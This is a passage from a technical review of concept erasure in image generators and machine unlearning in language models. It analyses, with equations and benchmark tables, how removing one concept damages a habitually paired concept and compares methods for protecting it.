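The example is ambiguous because *The Starry Night* is one of Van Gogh's best-known paintings, so the phrase nearly names him. A prompt for stars over a harbour would better test whether an ordinary paired concept evokes him. Less specific words can certainly trigger associations, though. In an earlier benchmark that Fuchi and Takagi cite, the prompt "model, an oil painting" produced a nude about 13% of the time.

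Fuchi and Takagi also tested eleven methods more systematically. They had a language model write prompts that suggest a target without naming it, such as one about a lone oak under a swirling starry night, and looked for prompts that made the unedited model produce the target. Their score for a prompt $p$ is

$$M_2 = \lambda\,\cos\big(\mathrm{IE}(f(p)),\, \mathrm{IE}(f_C(p))\big),$$

where $f(p)$ and $f_C(p)$ are the pictures before and after erasure and IE is an image encoder. The factor λ is zero if the target still appears and one if it doesn't, so a high score requires the target to vanish and the rest of the picture to stay similar.

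The average score across four artistic styles was 0.18 for ESD, 0.21 for SPM, 0.29 for MACE, 0.33 for UCE and 0.42 for Receler. A related score for prompts that named the artist was above 0.92 for every method. Because Fuchi and Takagi searched for prompts that worked on the original model, these results overstate how often an ordinary prompt would bring the style back. But they show that a method can stop the artist's name from producing the style while leaving the effect of associated words largely intact.

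A method could stop "stars" from recalling Van Gogh by weakening only the link between them, and these results give no reason to think it has to ruin "stars" as well. Receler, which did best of these five, also did the most damage to partners in EraseBench, but UCE came second and did the least damage. The comparison is imperfect, because the score favours UCE to some extent (pictures that change little score higher) and the two benchmarks used different targets.

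### Newer image generators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its close relatives. Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use *flow matching*, in which the network predicts a velocity (how a noisy latent should move to become a picture) instead of the noise. *EraseAnything++* (2026) adapts ESD's loss to Flux by replacing the noise predictions with velocities. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that also suppresses attention to the target's name and adds terms to preserve irrelevant concepts. The partner can still be damaged in the same two ways, because the velocity for "lock" may move the latent toward a picture that includes keys, and the prompt "key" still shares weights with "lock".

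Lists of concepts to preserve may not protect the other concept in the pair. *EraseAnything++* has a language model suggest concepts that differ in meaning from the target, and uses three of them in each round of training. Such a list would tend to leave out keys when the target is a lock.

Nobody seems to have published a test of habitual pairs on these generators. Kumar and colleagues still found collateral damage when they used UCE on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they did not report damage to habitual partners separately. Flux would be an interesting case because it relies heavily on T5, a text encoder trained without images. A lock and a key might be easier to separate in Flux if CLIP's training on images and captions causes much of the overlap between paired concepts, but changing the encoder will make little difference if appearing together in text is enough to link them.

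## Unlearning in language models

To remove the concept of locks from a language model, engineers usually fine-tune it on text about locks with a loss that makes this text less likely. The same weights also hold information about keys, and much of the text about locks mentions keys, so this training can also damage the concept of keys, much as it can in an image generator. Calculus gives the approximate size of this damage for a single training step.

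### Gradient ascent, the KL penalty and NPO

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and let $\ell = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the loss. Ordinary training lowers the average loss. *Gradient ascent* raises it on the forget set $F$ by taking steps of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_F[\ell].$$

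The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. The gradient with respect to the correct token's score also grows as the model forgets. Its size is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

A common variant adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a retain set $R$. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_F[\ell] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

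where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Another variant, *gradient difference*, simply continues ordinary training on the retain set while raising the loss on the forget set.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. Its loss is

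$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}.$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent step for each passage, multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a passage whose log-likelihood has fallen by 20 has a weight of about 0.24. Passages that the model has largely forgotten therefore have little further effect on training.

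### What one step does to the partner

Let $\ell_B$ be the loss on text about the target and $\ell_A$ the loss on text about the partner, with gradients $g_B$ and $g_A$. One step of gradient ascent on the target changes the parameters by $\eta g_B$. If the step is small, the partner's loss becomes

$$\ell_A(\theta + \eta g_B) \approx \ell_A(\theta) + \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

The target's own loss rises by about $\eta\|g_B\|^2$. Dividing one increase by the other gives the damage ratio for that step:

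$$\frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2} = \cos(g_A, g_B)\,\frac{\|g_A\|}{\|g_B\|}.$$

In a model with only two parameters, the gradient might be (3, 1) for text about locks and (1, 2) for text about keys, which gives a dot product of 5. With a step size of 0.01, one step toward removing "lock" raises the loss on locks by 0.10 and the loss on keys by 0.05, so the damage ratio is 0.5. One step toward removing "key" raises both losses by 0.05, a ratio of 1. Because the gradient for keys is shorter, engineers need more steps to remove "key", and each step harms "lock" as much as a step toward removing "lock" harms "key". If the dot product were zero, removing one concept would leave the other unharmed, and if it were negative, the model's predictions about the other would improve.

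The dot product is likely to be positive for paired concepts, partly because the partner appears in the forget set. In the earlier example of 1,000 text windows, half of those with "lock" also contained "key". Gradient ascent on "he turned the key in the lock" lowers the probability of every token in the sentence, including "key". Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues criticise conventional methods for this in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* and propose unlearning only a selected subset of the tokens. The engineers may want "key" to become less likely in a sentence about locks, but the model is damaged if it also predicts "key" less well in "she dropped her car key".

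Facts to be forgotten can also share a document with facts to be kept. *DUSK* (2026) tests this with documents that contain both facts unique to the forget set and facts that also appear in retained text. It reports that nine recent methods often removed the documents' wording, but they either erased shared facts or failed to forget the unique ones completely.

The KL penalty has no effect on the first training step, because the edited model and the original start out identical, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this imbalance for a similar penalty, with the forget loss dominating early in training and the retain loss taking over later. Near the starting point, the KL penalty grows with the square of the change in the parameters, so it mainly limits damage that has already begun. It also covers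 only the texts in the retain set. NPO also takes the same first step as plain gradient ascent, because all its weights start at 1.

The dot product at the start is only a rough guide to the final damage, because the gradients change over hundreds of steps and common optimisers rescale the step for each parameter. Qin and colleagues found that gradient similarity did not predict which unrelated facts an edit would harm, but their edits included special protection for common keys, which plain gradient ascent lacks. Nobody seems to have tested whether gradient similarity predicts damage between habitually paired concepts.

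### Damage falls with distance but does not stop

Su and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of how far the damage spreads. They divided WikiText-103 into passages, grouped these by meaning into ten topics, and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured perplexity on the set itself, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. They used gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate a version of its own predictions in which the tokens to forget have lower scores.

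With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on text about the same topic and 2.4-fold on text about distant topics. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the damage ratios, which divide the rise in loss on other text by the intended rise on the forget set, are about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for distant topics. The order was the same for both models and all three algorithms, but the size of the damage varied between forget sets.

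NPO and UNDIAL had much smaller effects. They raised perplexity on the forget sets by 5% to 65%, whereas gradient ascent raised it almost 13-fold on Qwen. Su and colleagues connect the difference to the lack of a retain term in gradient ascent. But a 5% rise on the passages to be forgotten is very little forgetting, so the smaller damage does not by itself show that NPO is more selective.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage ratio before unlearning. For each combination of a forget set and an evaluation set, they computed 80 features, mostly from the texts and their sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a passage). They then trained three kinds of regression model on these features. The distance between the average embeddings of the two sets was by far the strongest predictor, with greater distance predicting less damage. Long documents and closely similar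 passages in the forget set were associated with more damage. On Llama, the best regression explained 82% to 85% of the variance when the researchers left out each topic in turn, and 58% to 87% on one topic they held back throughout.

It is less clear how well these predictions rank the risks, because the paper's rank correlations conflict. For UNDIAL on Llama, the correlation is 0.59 in a table but at least 0.86 in the text. In that table, using only the distance and similarity between the average embeddings worked as well as using all the features for UNDIAL, but worse for gradient ascent (0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56).

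Passages about keys lie close to passages about locks in such an embedding space, so this method would flag "key" as likely to be damaged by removing "lock". However, the distance does not show whether the passages have similar embeddings because they describe similar things or because they use many of the same words.

### Same subject, same word or same sentence form

Peleg and colleagues separated some of these causes. One of their unlearning targets is the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a US space shuttle was destroyed. They wrote several kinds of questions about knowledge that should survive, including other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. The shuttle is close to being a habitual partner of the disaster, since the two often appear in the same text. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly before and after unlearning.

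| Retained questions | Unedited | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Closely related topics | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| More distant topics | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Same sentence form, unrelated subject | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Same word, unrelated subject | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

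The questions with the same sentence form include one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, which resembles one about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The questions with the same word include one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean. RMU hardly affected related topics but destroyed the model's ability to answer questions about the shuttle. Its effect was triggered by the capitalised word "Challenger" wherever it appeared, but not by the lower-case word, so in this case a shared name seems to have mattered more than a shared subject.

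Despite the damage they caused, NPO and RMU did not make the model thoroughly forget the disaster. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if no form of the question brings it out. By that standard, NPO left 96% of the facts about the disaster in the model, and RMU left all of them. The shuttle scores are imprecise, though. They move in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 questions, of which the unedited model answered only 11 correctly.

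Much of this harm came from the choice of training data. The retain set in these runs had nothing about the shuttle itself and no questions chosen for their sentence form or shared words. When Peleg and colleagues added such questions, and more varied questions about the disaster, gradient difference removed more of the target and averaged 45.2% on all the retained questions, up from 23.8%. The unedited model averaged 51.1%. NPO's average stayed at about 40%, but it left 12% of the target's facts in the model, down from 96%. Facts about the shuttle remained the hardest to protect. In a later test with four targets and several models, the best method still lost between 2.7 and 9.4 points on other facts about the same subjects.

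In earlier work, sentence form seemed to matter more than subject. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, studied removing knowledge about named entities and compared the effects on several sets of neighbouring questions. Performance fell most on questions that shared the grammatical structure of the forgotten ones. Bushipaka et al. (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, distinguish these grammatically similar neighbours from direct neighbours, which are closely connected to the target, and indirect neighbours, which only resemble it or share its context. For the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi, the indirect neighbours include Petrarch and Leonardo Bruni.

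The dot product helps explain why sentence form matters. Questions with the same wording activate many of the same features, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that sentences syntactically similar to the forgotten content align with it in both representations and gradients. Unlearning "What is a lock used for?" might therefore damage "What is a ladder used for?" more than it damages a plain statement about keys. But Peleg and colleagues' results suggest that form doesn't always matter most. Under NPO, the model lost 28% of its correct answers to questions with the same form and 64% of its correct answers about the shuttle.

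A test of paired concepts is harder to interpret when the forget set consists of questions about locks and the test asks the same questions about keys, because the two sets share both a subject and a form. The model may also still know things about keys that it no longer produces in answer to a question. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, saw this with invented people. After they trained a model on questions to make it unlearn one attribute of some of the people, its accuracy on questions about the other people fell by 25%, but its accuracy in completing those other people's biographies fell by only 10%.

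### Facts that appear often are harder to remove

Krishnan and colleagues mainly studied how unlearning depends on how often facts appeared in training. They trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating those of one group ten times as often as the rest. Then they unlearned questions about either the repeated group or a less frequent one. Accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both. But when completing the biographies, the model remained about 20 percentage points more accurate on the repeated group. Larger models kept more of the biographies, though they appeared to forget the answers equally well.

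The researchers found the same tendency in OLMo-7B, a language model whose training data is public. For facts about capitals, authors and other topics, they counted how often the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that data. The frequent facts had at least 100 times the count of the rare ones, and the model forgot the rare ones faster and more thoroughly.

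A link between two words that often appear together is harder to remove. This suggests that deleting the association between "lock" and "key" will take more training steps than deleting one between a rare pair, and each extra step may harm the other concept. That harm is only an inference, because Krishnan and colleagues measured how well the target was removed and how well the model did on unrelated material, but did not test the two concepts in a fact separately.

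Popularity has a similar effect, according to *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle calls it a barrier to unlearning. When the model learned a fact may also matter. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) used 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database, labelled by popularity. Fine-tuning a model on the facts before unlearning them made the forgetting smoother and gave 10–50% higher retention. Unlearning directly from the pretrained model was unstable and sometimes ruined other knowledge. Many benchmarks fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them, so they may underestimate the damage from removing one concept of a pair like lock and key, which a model learns in pretraining.

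### Connected facts inside the forgotten subject

A fact can also be hard to remove because it has many connections to other facts. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with graphs of which names appear together. Their graph for Harry Potter links 1,296 characters, places and other entities through 35,922 connections, weighted by how often they share a chapter. A second graph covers US senators from 2000 to 2010 and has 1,550 entities and 53,835 connections, based on Wikipedia articles. For each question $x$, they computed a score from the entities it names:

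$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \mathrm{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often the question names entity $n$, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest of a few central entities. A question that names one central character and one character two links away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

They then removed each subject from four models with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, using two methods. The first, WHP, trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. The second is gradient ascent with a KL penalty.

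| Model | Correlation between connectedness and correct answers (r) |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Before unlearning, the models answered questions about well-connected entities more accurately. WHP weakened this relation, and gradient ascent with KL reversed it for both subjects in all four models. The correlations after gradient ascent are consistent but weak, since an r of −0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variance. The score also depends as much on a question's wording as on the fact it asks about.

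Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by shared parameters. A well-connected fact uses parameters that many other forgotten facts also use, so gradient ascent disturbs them again and again. The dot-product argument gives the same answer. If the method takes a step on all the forgotten facts together, the loss on fact $i$ rises by roughly

$$\eta \sum_{j \in F} g_i \cdot g_j,$$

and a fact that overlaps with many others collects a contribution from each. WHP trains the model toward generic text instead of directly raising the loss on the facts, so this sum does not describe it.

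All the facts in these correlations belong to the subject that the models should forget. The study therefore measures which parts of the target survive, not harm to a partner concept that should stay, and a negative correlation counts as successful removal. A retained concept could accumulate damage through the same sum if its gradient overlaps with those of many forgotten facts, though a KL penalty might protect it. Shah and colleagues did not test this.

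### No experiment isolates co-occurrence

No published experiment seems to vary how often two concepts occur together while keeping their similarity fixed, and measure how unlearning one affects the other. Su and colleagues varied how close the concepts were in meaning. Krishnan and colleagues counted co-occurrence but used it to study how hard the target is to forget. In Peleg and colleagues' test, the shuttle shares a name, a subject and much text with the disaster, so any of these could account for the damage.

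*Opt-Out* (2024) uses joint mentions to choose neighbours. For each person to be forgotten (the target), it selects ten other people whose Wikipedia pages link to and mention the target, and whom the target's page links to and mentions. It includes facts about these people in the retain set. It does not compare these neighbours with people of the same profession and period who rarely appear in the same text as the target.

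Researchers could use invented biographies to test fairly easily whether unlearning one person does more damage to a model's knowledge of another when the two often appear together. They could give the people in each pair the same kinds of attributes, mention some pairs together in a hundred passages and never mention the others together. After training a model on the passages, they could unlearn one person from each pair and compare the damage to the other person between the two groups. Every person would need to appear equally often, because frequency also affects unlearning. Without such a test, researchers cannot tell from the language-model evidence how much of the damage comes from co-occurrence.

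### When the partner lets the model infer the target

Engineers may sometimes have to remove facts about the partner deliberately, because the model could use them to infer the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Harry Potter. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly, which implies that they are siblings. *Deep unlearning* is the stricter goal of removing a fact so that the model cannot infer it from anything it retains.

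Wang and colleagues call a set of facts that together imply the target a supporting path. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, the strength of a path $P$ is

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t),$$

because the inference needs every fact on the path. Deep unlearning requires both the model's confidence in the target and the strength of every path to fall below a chosen threshold. Weakening one fact on each path is enough, so engineers can look for the cheapest set of facts that breaks all the paths, known as a minimum cut.

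Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that Arthur is Ginny's father, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother, and 0.6 that Molly is Ginny's mother. If each fact's weight equals the model's confidence in it, removing all four facts removes a total weight of 3.0. The minimum cut removes only the two facts about Ginny, with a total weight of 1.3. The model would still forget who Ginny's parents are, which was not part of the request.

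Wang and colleagues tried three forget sets on two recent models: the targets alone, the targets with all their supporting facts, and the targets with a minimum cut. For a demanding test, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths as targets. The results below are for NPO with a retain loss. "Paths weakened" is 0 when every supporting path is as strong as before and 1 when all are broken. "Neighbours kept" is the share of nearby facts for which the model still gives its original answer.

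| Facts removed | Gemma 4 31B: paths weakened | Gemma 4 31B: neighbours kept | Qwen3.5-27B: paths weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| All supporting facts too | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Minimum cut too | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the forgetting with little damage to the neighbours. On Gemma, it protected them mainly by leaving many paths usable. The algorithm also made a large difference. With SimNPO, a version of NPO that does not compare the model with the original, removing all the supporting facts from Gemma weakened the paths by 0.809 and kept 0.790 of the neighbours. Plain gradient ascent on the same facts reduced both the neighbours' score and the score on a general reasoning test to zero. A collapse on that scale is a failure of training rather than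 a necessary effect of breaking the inference.

The neighbours' score excludes the supporting facts because the method deliberately removes some or all of them. So if a fact about the partner lies on a supporting path, losing it does not count as damage in the table. The measure of forgetting is also incomplete, because it tests whether the model still holds the facts needed for an inference but not whether the model would make that inference.

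An engineer could protect an important fact about the partner concept by giving it a very high weight, so that the minimum cut goes through other facts. This works only if every path contains a fact the engineer is willing to lose. If the engineer keeps all four facts about the Weasley parents, the model can still infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

Locks and keys raise the same conflict, since it is hard to explain what a key is for without implying that something holds the door shut until the key turns. To be unable to infer that locks exist, the model has to lose much of its knowledge of what a key is, whichever algorithm the engineers use. If they only want it to stop describing locks and how they work, it can still know what a key is for.

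## Protecting the partner while the target is removed

The plainest way to protect keys while removing locks is to put "key" in the retain set. In an image generator this usually means adding a term to the loss. For each retained prompt $r$, the edited model's noise prediction should stay close to the original's:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, r)\big\|_2^2 .$$

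To see how much a retain set helps, Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added related animals, such as the tiger and the panther, to the retain set one at a time. The related animals came out better than without a retain set, but they were still distorted and worse than before the erasure. The more related animals they added, the more the cat reappeared. Retaining unrelated concepts (a house, an elephant and a boat) did not prevent the distortions.

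They show this with sample pictures and give no success rates, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Cats and tigers also look alike, so a model that has to keep a tiger's ears, whiskers and fur keeps much of what it needs to draw a cat. A key and a padlock have little shape in common, so resemblance should contribute less to the target's return.

With a habitual pair, the retain loss could also bring the target back. Suppose the original model adds a lock to 30% of its pictures when the prompt is "a key". The retain loss is lowest when the edited model behaves exactly as before, which includes adding those locks, so it works against the part of the loss that removes locks. Engineers could reduce this conflict by computing the retain loss only on pictures of keys that contain no lock.

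### How ReCARE chooses what to keep

Someone also has to think of the right concepts to put in a retain set. Kim and colleagues automate this with ReCARE, a method that searches pictures of the target for its partners.

The unedited model first generates 500 pictures from a prompt such as "A photo of a nude person". CLIP then finds the 50 words in its vocabulary that best match each picture. The 100 most frequent words across all the pictures become the candidates for protection. For nudity, they include "person" and "woman", but also "naked", which should be removed, and "scarlett", an irrelevant first name.

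The next step measures how far each candidate lies from the target. If $e_c$ is the target's text vector and $e_t$ the candidate's, the distance is the length of what remains of $e_t$ after an orthogonal projection removes the target's direction:

$$r(e_t) = \big\|e_t\,(I - e_c e_c^\top)\big\|_2 .$$

For vectors of length 1, this equals $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, the quantity used earlier to measure damage to a partner's direction. ReCARE sorts the candidates into six clusters. It discards the cluster with the smallest average distance as too close to the target and the cluster with the largest as irrelevant.

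Some words in the remaining clusters may still suggest the target. To find them, ReCARE leaves out one word at a time and computes the average vector of the others in its cluster. It drops the word if leaving it out moves that average noticeably further from the target than leaving out a typical word does. When the target is nudity, this removes "stripped" and "body". Between 40 and 70 words remain, and they form the list $D$ of concepts to keep.

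Training then combines the retain loss, applied to prompts such as "A photo of a woman", with an erase loss. ReCARE borrows STEREO's search for artificial word vectors that bring the target back. Together with the target's name these form a set $H$, and $\epsilon_{\text{erase}}$ is the average erase direction computed from them. The erase loss is

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, D) - \epsilon_{\text{erase}}\big) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, H)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

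ESD has a similar loss, but it starts from the prediction for the empty prompt. ReCARE starts from the prediction for the concepts to keep and subtracts the target from it. A prompt for nudity should then steer the model towards an ordinary person rather than away from everything in a nude picture.

Both the removal and the protection worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Target | Partner | Partner's CARE score, before → after | Target still appears (%) | Target after textual inversion, before → after (%) |
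|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | person | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0 | 56.8 → 11.1 |
| Van Gogh | stars | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0 | 64.4 → 6.0 |
| Tench | fresh water | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0 | 98.0 → 0.4 |

The zero for nudity comes from 440 pictures. On a larger set of 4,703 prompts, a detector still counted 37 exposed body parts, compared with 209 for the unedited model and 20 for STEREO.

The main results score only one partner for each target. Across "person" and the nine related words, however, ReCARE averaged 0.95 and STEREO averaged 0.31. Kim and colleagues also combined stars with the moon, mountains or a seascape, and CLIP ranked both concepts in the top two for at least 91% of the pictures.

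All of these partners are on the list of words that ReCARE trains the model to keep. The test prompts are worded differently ("a calm depiction of stars" instead of "A photo of stars"), but the concepts are the same. The results therefore show that the method protects the partners it finds, but not what happens to those it misses. ReCARE can miss a partner because it always discards the cluster of words closest to the target, whether or not those words are harmful. If "key" lies very near "lock" in CLIP's text space, it may end up in that cluster and lose its protection. The word "body" lost its protection in a similar way, and Kim and colleagues do not report how well the edited model draws a body.

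### A longer list is not a safer one

Sorting the words turns out to matter more for removing the target than for preserving the partner. Kim and colleagues switched off parts of the selection and erased nudity again:

| Words kept | "Person" (CARE score) | Nudity after textual inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both selection steps | 0.94 | 11.1 |
| Clusters only | 0.93 | 16.4 |
| Word-by-word pruning only | 0.90 | 25.0 |
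| All 100 candidates | 0.88 | 27.1 |

Keeping every word that accompanies the target more than doubled the rate at which nudity came back, as one would expect from a list that includes "naked". More surprisingly, the longer list also protected "person" slightly less well. Irrelevant and harmful words may pull the training in directions unrelated to people, but the difference of 0.06 may also partly be chance, since Kim and colleagues give one figure for each setting.

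The cat and tiger experiment lacked these numbers, which suggest a more hopeful reading of it. The target returns when the retained concepts contain something of it, so retaining a partner that contains nothing of the target need not bring it back.

### Where to send the target

Many methods redirect the target to an anchor, and the choice of anchor affects the partner even when the retain set stays the same. In the rough linear model of fine-tuning, the output for the partner's prompt changes by $\rho\,\Delta_B$, where $\Delta_B$ is the change in the target's output. With an anchor, $\Delta_B$ is the anchor's output minus the target's original output, so the effect on the partner depends on the anchor.

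Suppose again that ρ is 0.6 and that "lock" adds one unit of lock and half a unit of key to a picture. Redirecting "lock" to the empty prompt removes both, so the prompt "key" loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units of key. But if the anchor is a prompt that adds half a unit of key and no lock, such as "a key on a hook", then $\Delta_B$ contains no change in keys, and the prompt "key" loses only its tendency to add locks. In this simplified example, the best anchor for a habitual pair keeps the partner and leaves out the target. ReCARE's erase loss roughly does this.

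Real generators are less predictable than the linear model. When Amara and colleagues redirected Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat (a cat famous from internet jokes) to "Internet meme", other concepts were not consistently preserved better. Kim and colleagues tried several anchors in STEREO while removing nudity. A detector found a person in 64% of the pictures prompted with "A person" when the anchor was "person", 92% when it was "figure", and 44% when it was a list of ImageNet labels. Using the partner as the anchor was thus not the best choice, and the linear model would not have predicted that "figure" would do better.

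Bui and colleagues compared seven anchors for each of five objects. Synonyms harmed other objects least but also removed the target least, because they hardly changed the model. Unrelated objects did about as much harm as the empty prompt. Closely related concepts that are not synonyms worked best. Redirecting "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", another breed of dog, requires a smaller change to the weights than redirecting it to the empty prompt, so it disturbs other concepts less.

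Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such an anchor during training. Leaving out the noisy picture and the time step, and writing $c_e$ for the target and $c_t$ for the anchor, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{c_t}\;\Big[\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The inner step picks the anchor that makes the bracket largest. The first term is small for synonyms of the target, so maximising it rules them out. The second term measures how much the edit has disturbed the anchor, so maximising it favours the concepts that the erasure is damaging most. The outer step then trains the model to map the target to that anchor while restoring the anchor's own output. AGE repeats both steps, so it keeps repairing the neighbour that is currently most damaged. The anchor can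 also be a mixture of several words, which makes the search easier because the program can adjust the proportions gradually.

AGE did very well on its own test, though the objects in it, which include a church and a French horn, are not habitual partners. The test removed five of ten object classes at a time and kept the other five. A classifier placed the right class in its top five for 95.6% of AGE's pictures of the kept objects, compared with 97.6% for the unedited model, 79.9% for the next best method and 49.5% for UCE. AGE's removal was slightly less complete, keeping the removed classes out of the top five in 95.7% of pictures, compared with 100% for UCE.

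The advantage shrinks on real partners. Kim and colleagues applied AGE to their three targets and got a CARE score of 0.79 for "person" and 0.75 for stars, both below ReCARE and ESD. "Fresh water" kept its full score of 0.95, but the tench still appeared in 64% of the pictures, so AGE had protected the water largely by failing to remove the fish. When AGE removed nudity in its own tests, the anchors it found included "model", "drawing" and "toy". Its search favors any concept that the edit has disturbed, and nothing ensures that this is the concept people most want to keep.

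### Sibling concepts

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the choice before training starts. They look for "sibling exclusive concepts", which belong to the same category as the target but can't be the same thing. For example, dog is a sibling of cat, and avocado is a sibling of banana.

They first compared five types of anchor on ten targets, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how far the scores for the target and for nearby concepts fell, and the damage ratio calculated from those two drops.

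| Anchor | Example for "cat" | Fall for target (%) | Fall for nearby concepts (%) | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | kitten | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Look-alike | tiger | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| General term or empty prompt | animal | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
| Sibling | raccoon | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | chair | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.18 |

Unrelated anchors damaged the partner most, but they also removed the most of the target. Per unit of removal, they did slightly less damage than the empty prompt. Sibling anchors did the least damage per unit of removal, though only modestly less than unrelated anchors. When an anchor does less damage, much of the reason is that it erases less of the target.

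To find a good sibling, SELECT has a large language model suggest candidates and puts them through two tests. For the first, the language model lists words that the target brings to mind, such as "red", "wound" and "stain" for blood. BERT scores how strongly the target and each candidate are associated with those words, and SELECT rejects the candidates with the strongest associations. Otherwise a prompt about a wound might still produce blood after the erasure. For the second test, SELECT replaces the target's name with each candidate in ordinary prompts and favors candidates that keep the sentence sounding natural, as measured by perplexity. The best candidate becomes the anchor, and the next best go into the retain set. For "cat", the anchor is "dog", and the retain set contains raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf.

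Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with SPEED, a closed-form method, and erased nine objects. CLIP recognised the target in 0.5% of the pictures, compared with 46% when SPEED used the empty prompt as the anchor. Other concepts scored slightly higher with SELECT than with the empty prompt, at 92.5% against 91.4% for nearby concepts and 97.0% against 94.6% for unrelated ones. The comparison somewhat overstates SELECT's advantage, because SPEED with an empty anchor barely worked on some objects and left cats recognisable in 85% of pictures.

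For a habitual pair, the first test works against the partner. The words that "lock" brings to mind surely include "key", so SELECT would reject an anchor such as "a key on a hook" and prefer something like a hinge, which belongs to the same category as a lock but has little to do with keys. The runners-up in the retain set have passed the same test, so they would tend to exclude the key as well. Siblings protect concepts that resemble the target, but not a partner that merely accompanies it. In the linear model, the prompt "key" loses as much of its key when "lock" is redirected to "hinge" as when "lock" is redirected to nothing, provided that the prompt "hinge" adds no keys.

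### Removing the target's other names

A target usually has other names and descriptions, and erasing these too can put the partner at risk. The method in *CRCE* (Coreference-Retention Concept Erasure) adds two terms to ESD's loss. One erases the target's synonyms and descriptions in the same way as the target. The other is a retain loss that protects concepts close to the target but different from it. A language model generates a list of 15 entries for each term and gives every entry a confidence rating. Entries with higher ratings get more weight in the loss.

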